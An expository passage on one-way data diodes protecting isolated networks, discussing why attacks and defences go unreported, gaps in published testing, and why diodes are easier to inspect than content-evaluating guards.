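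Attacks on isolated networks are hard to detect partly because of the isolation. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send automatically, and an air-gapped computer doesn't send any. Several frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them. ESET published its report on the 2019 embassy attack only in 2024.

Successful defence is even less visible. If an inward diode stops malware from sending out the imagery model's weights, the ministry may never learn that anyone tried to steal them. If the ministry does find the malware, it has good reason to stay silent, since an announcement would reveal to the attacker which tool had failed.

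Tests could fill part of this gap, but the published ones have a narrower scope. The penetration tests for the Arbit diode's certificate covered only the plug-in module, not a working site with proxies and careless staff. Story and den Besten tested reliability and did not try to force data back through the one-way link.

A more useful test would give an independent team control of the software on both sides of an installed diode, including the management network, and ask the team to send a file in the forbidden direction. The testers would publish their hours, methods and failures. DARPA disclosed similar details of its public test of secure processors, so secrecy about the product need not prevent publication.

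No public study appears to compare similar networks with and without diodes, either. Such a study would be hard to do well. Organisations that buy diodes probably also have better-trained staff and stricter rules, which would make the diodes look more effective than they are. But those organisations also hold more valuable secrets and attract better attackers, which would make the diodes look less effective than they are.

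The lack of statistics matters less for a diode because an inspector can open the receiving module and confirm that it has no transmitter. The inspector would learn little from opening a guard, which has to evaluate content.
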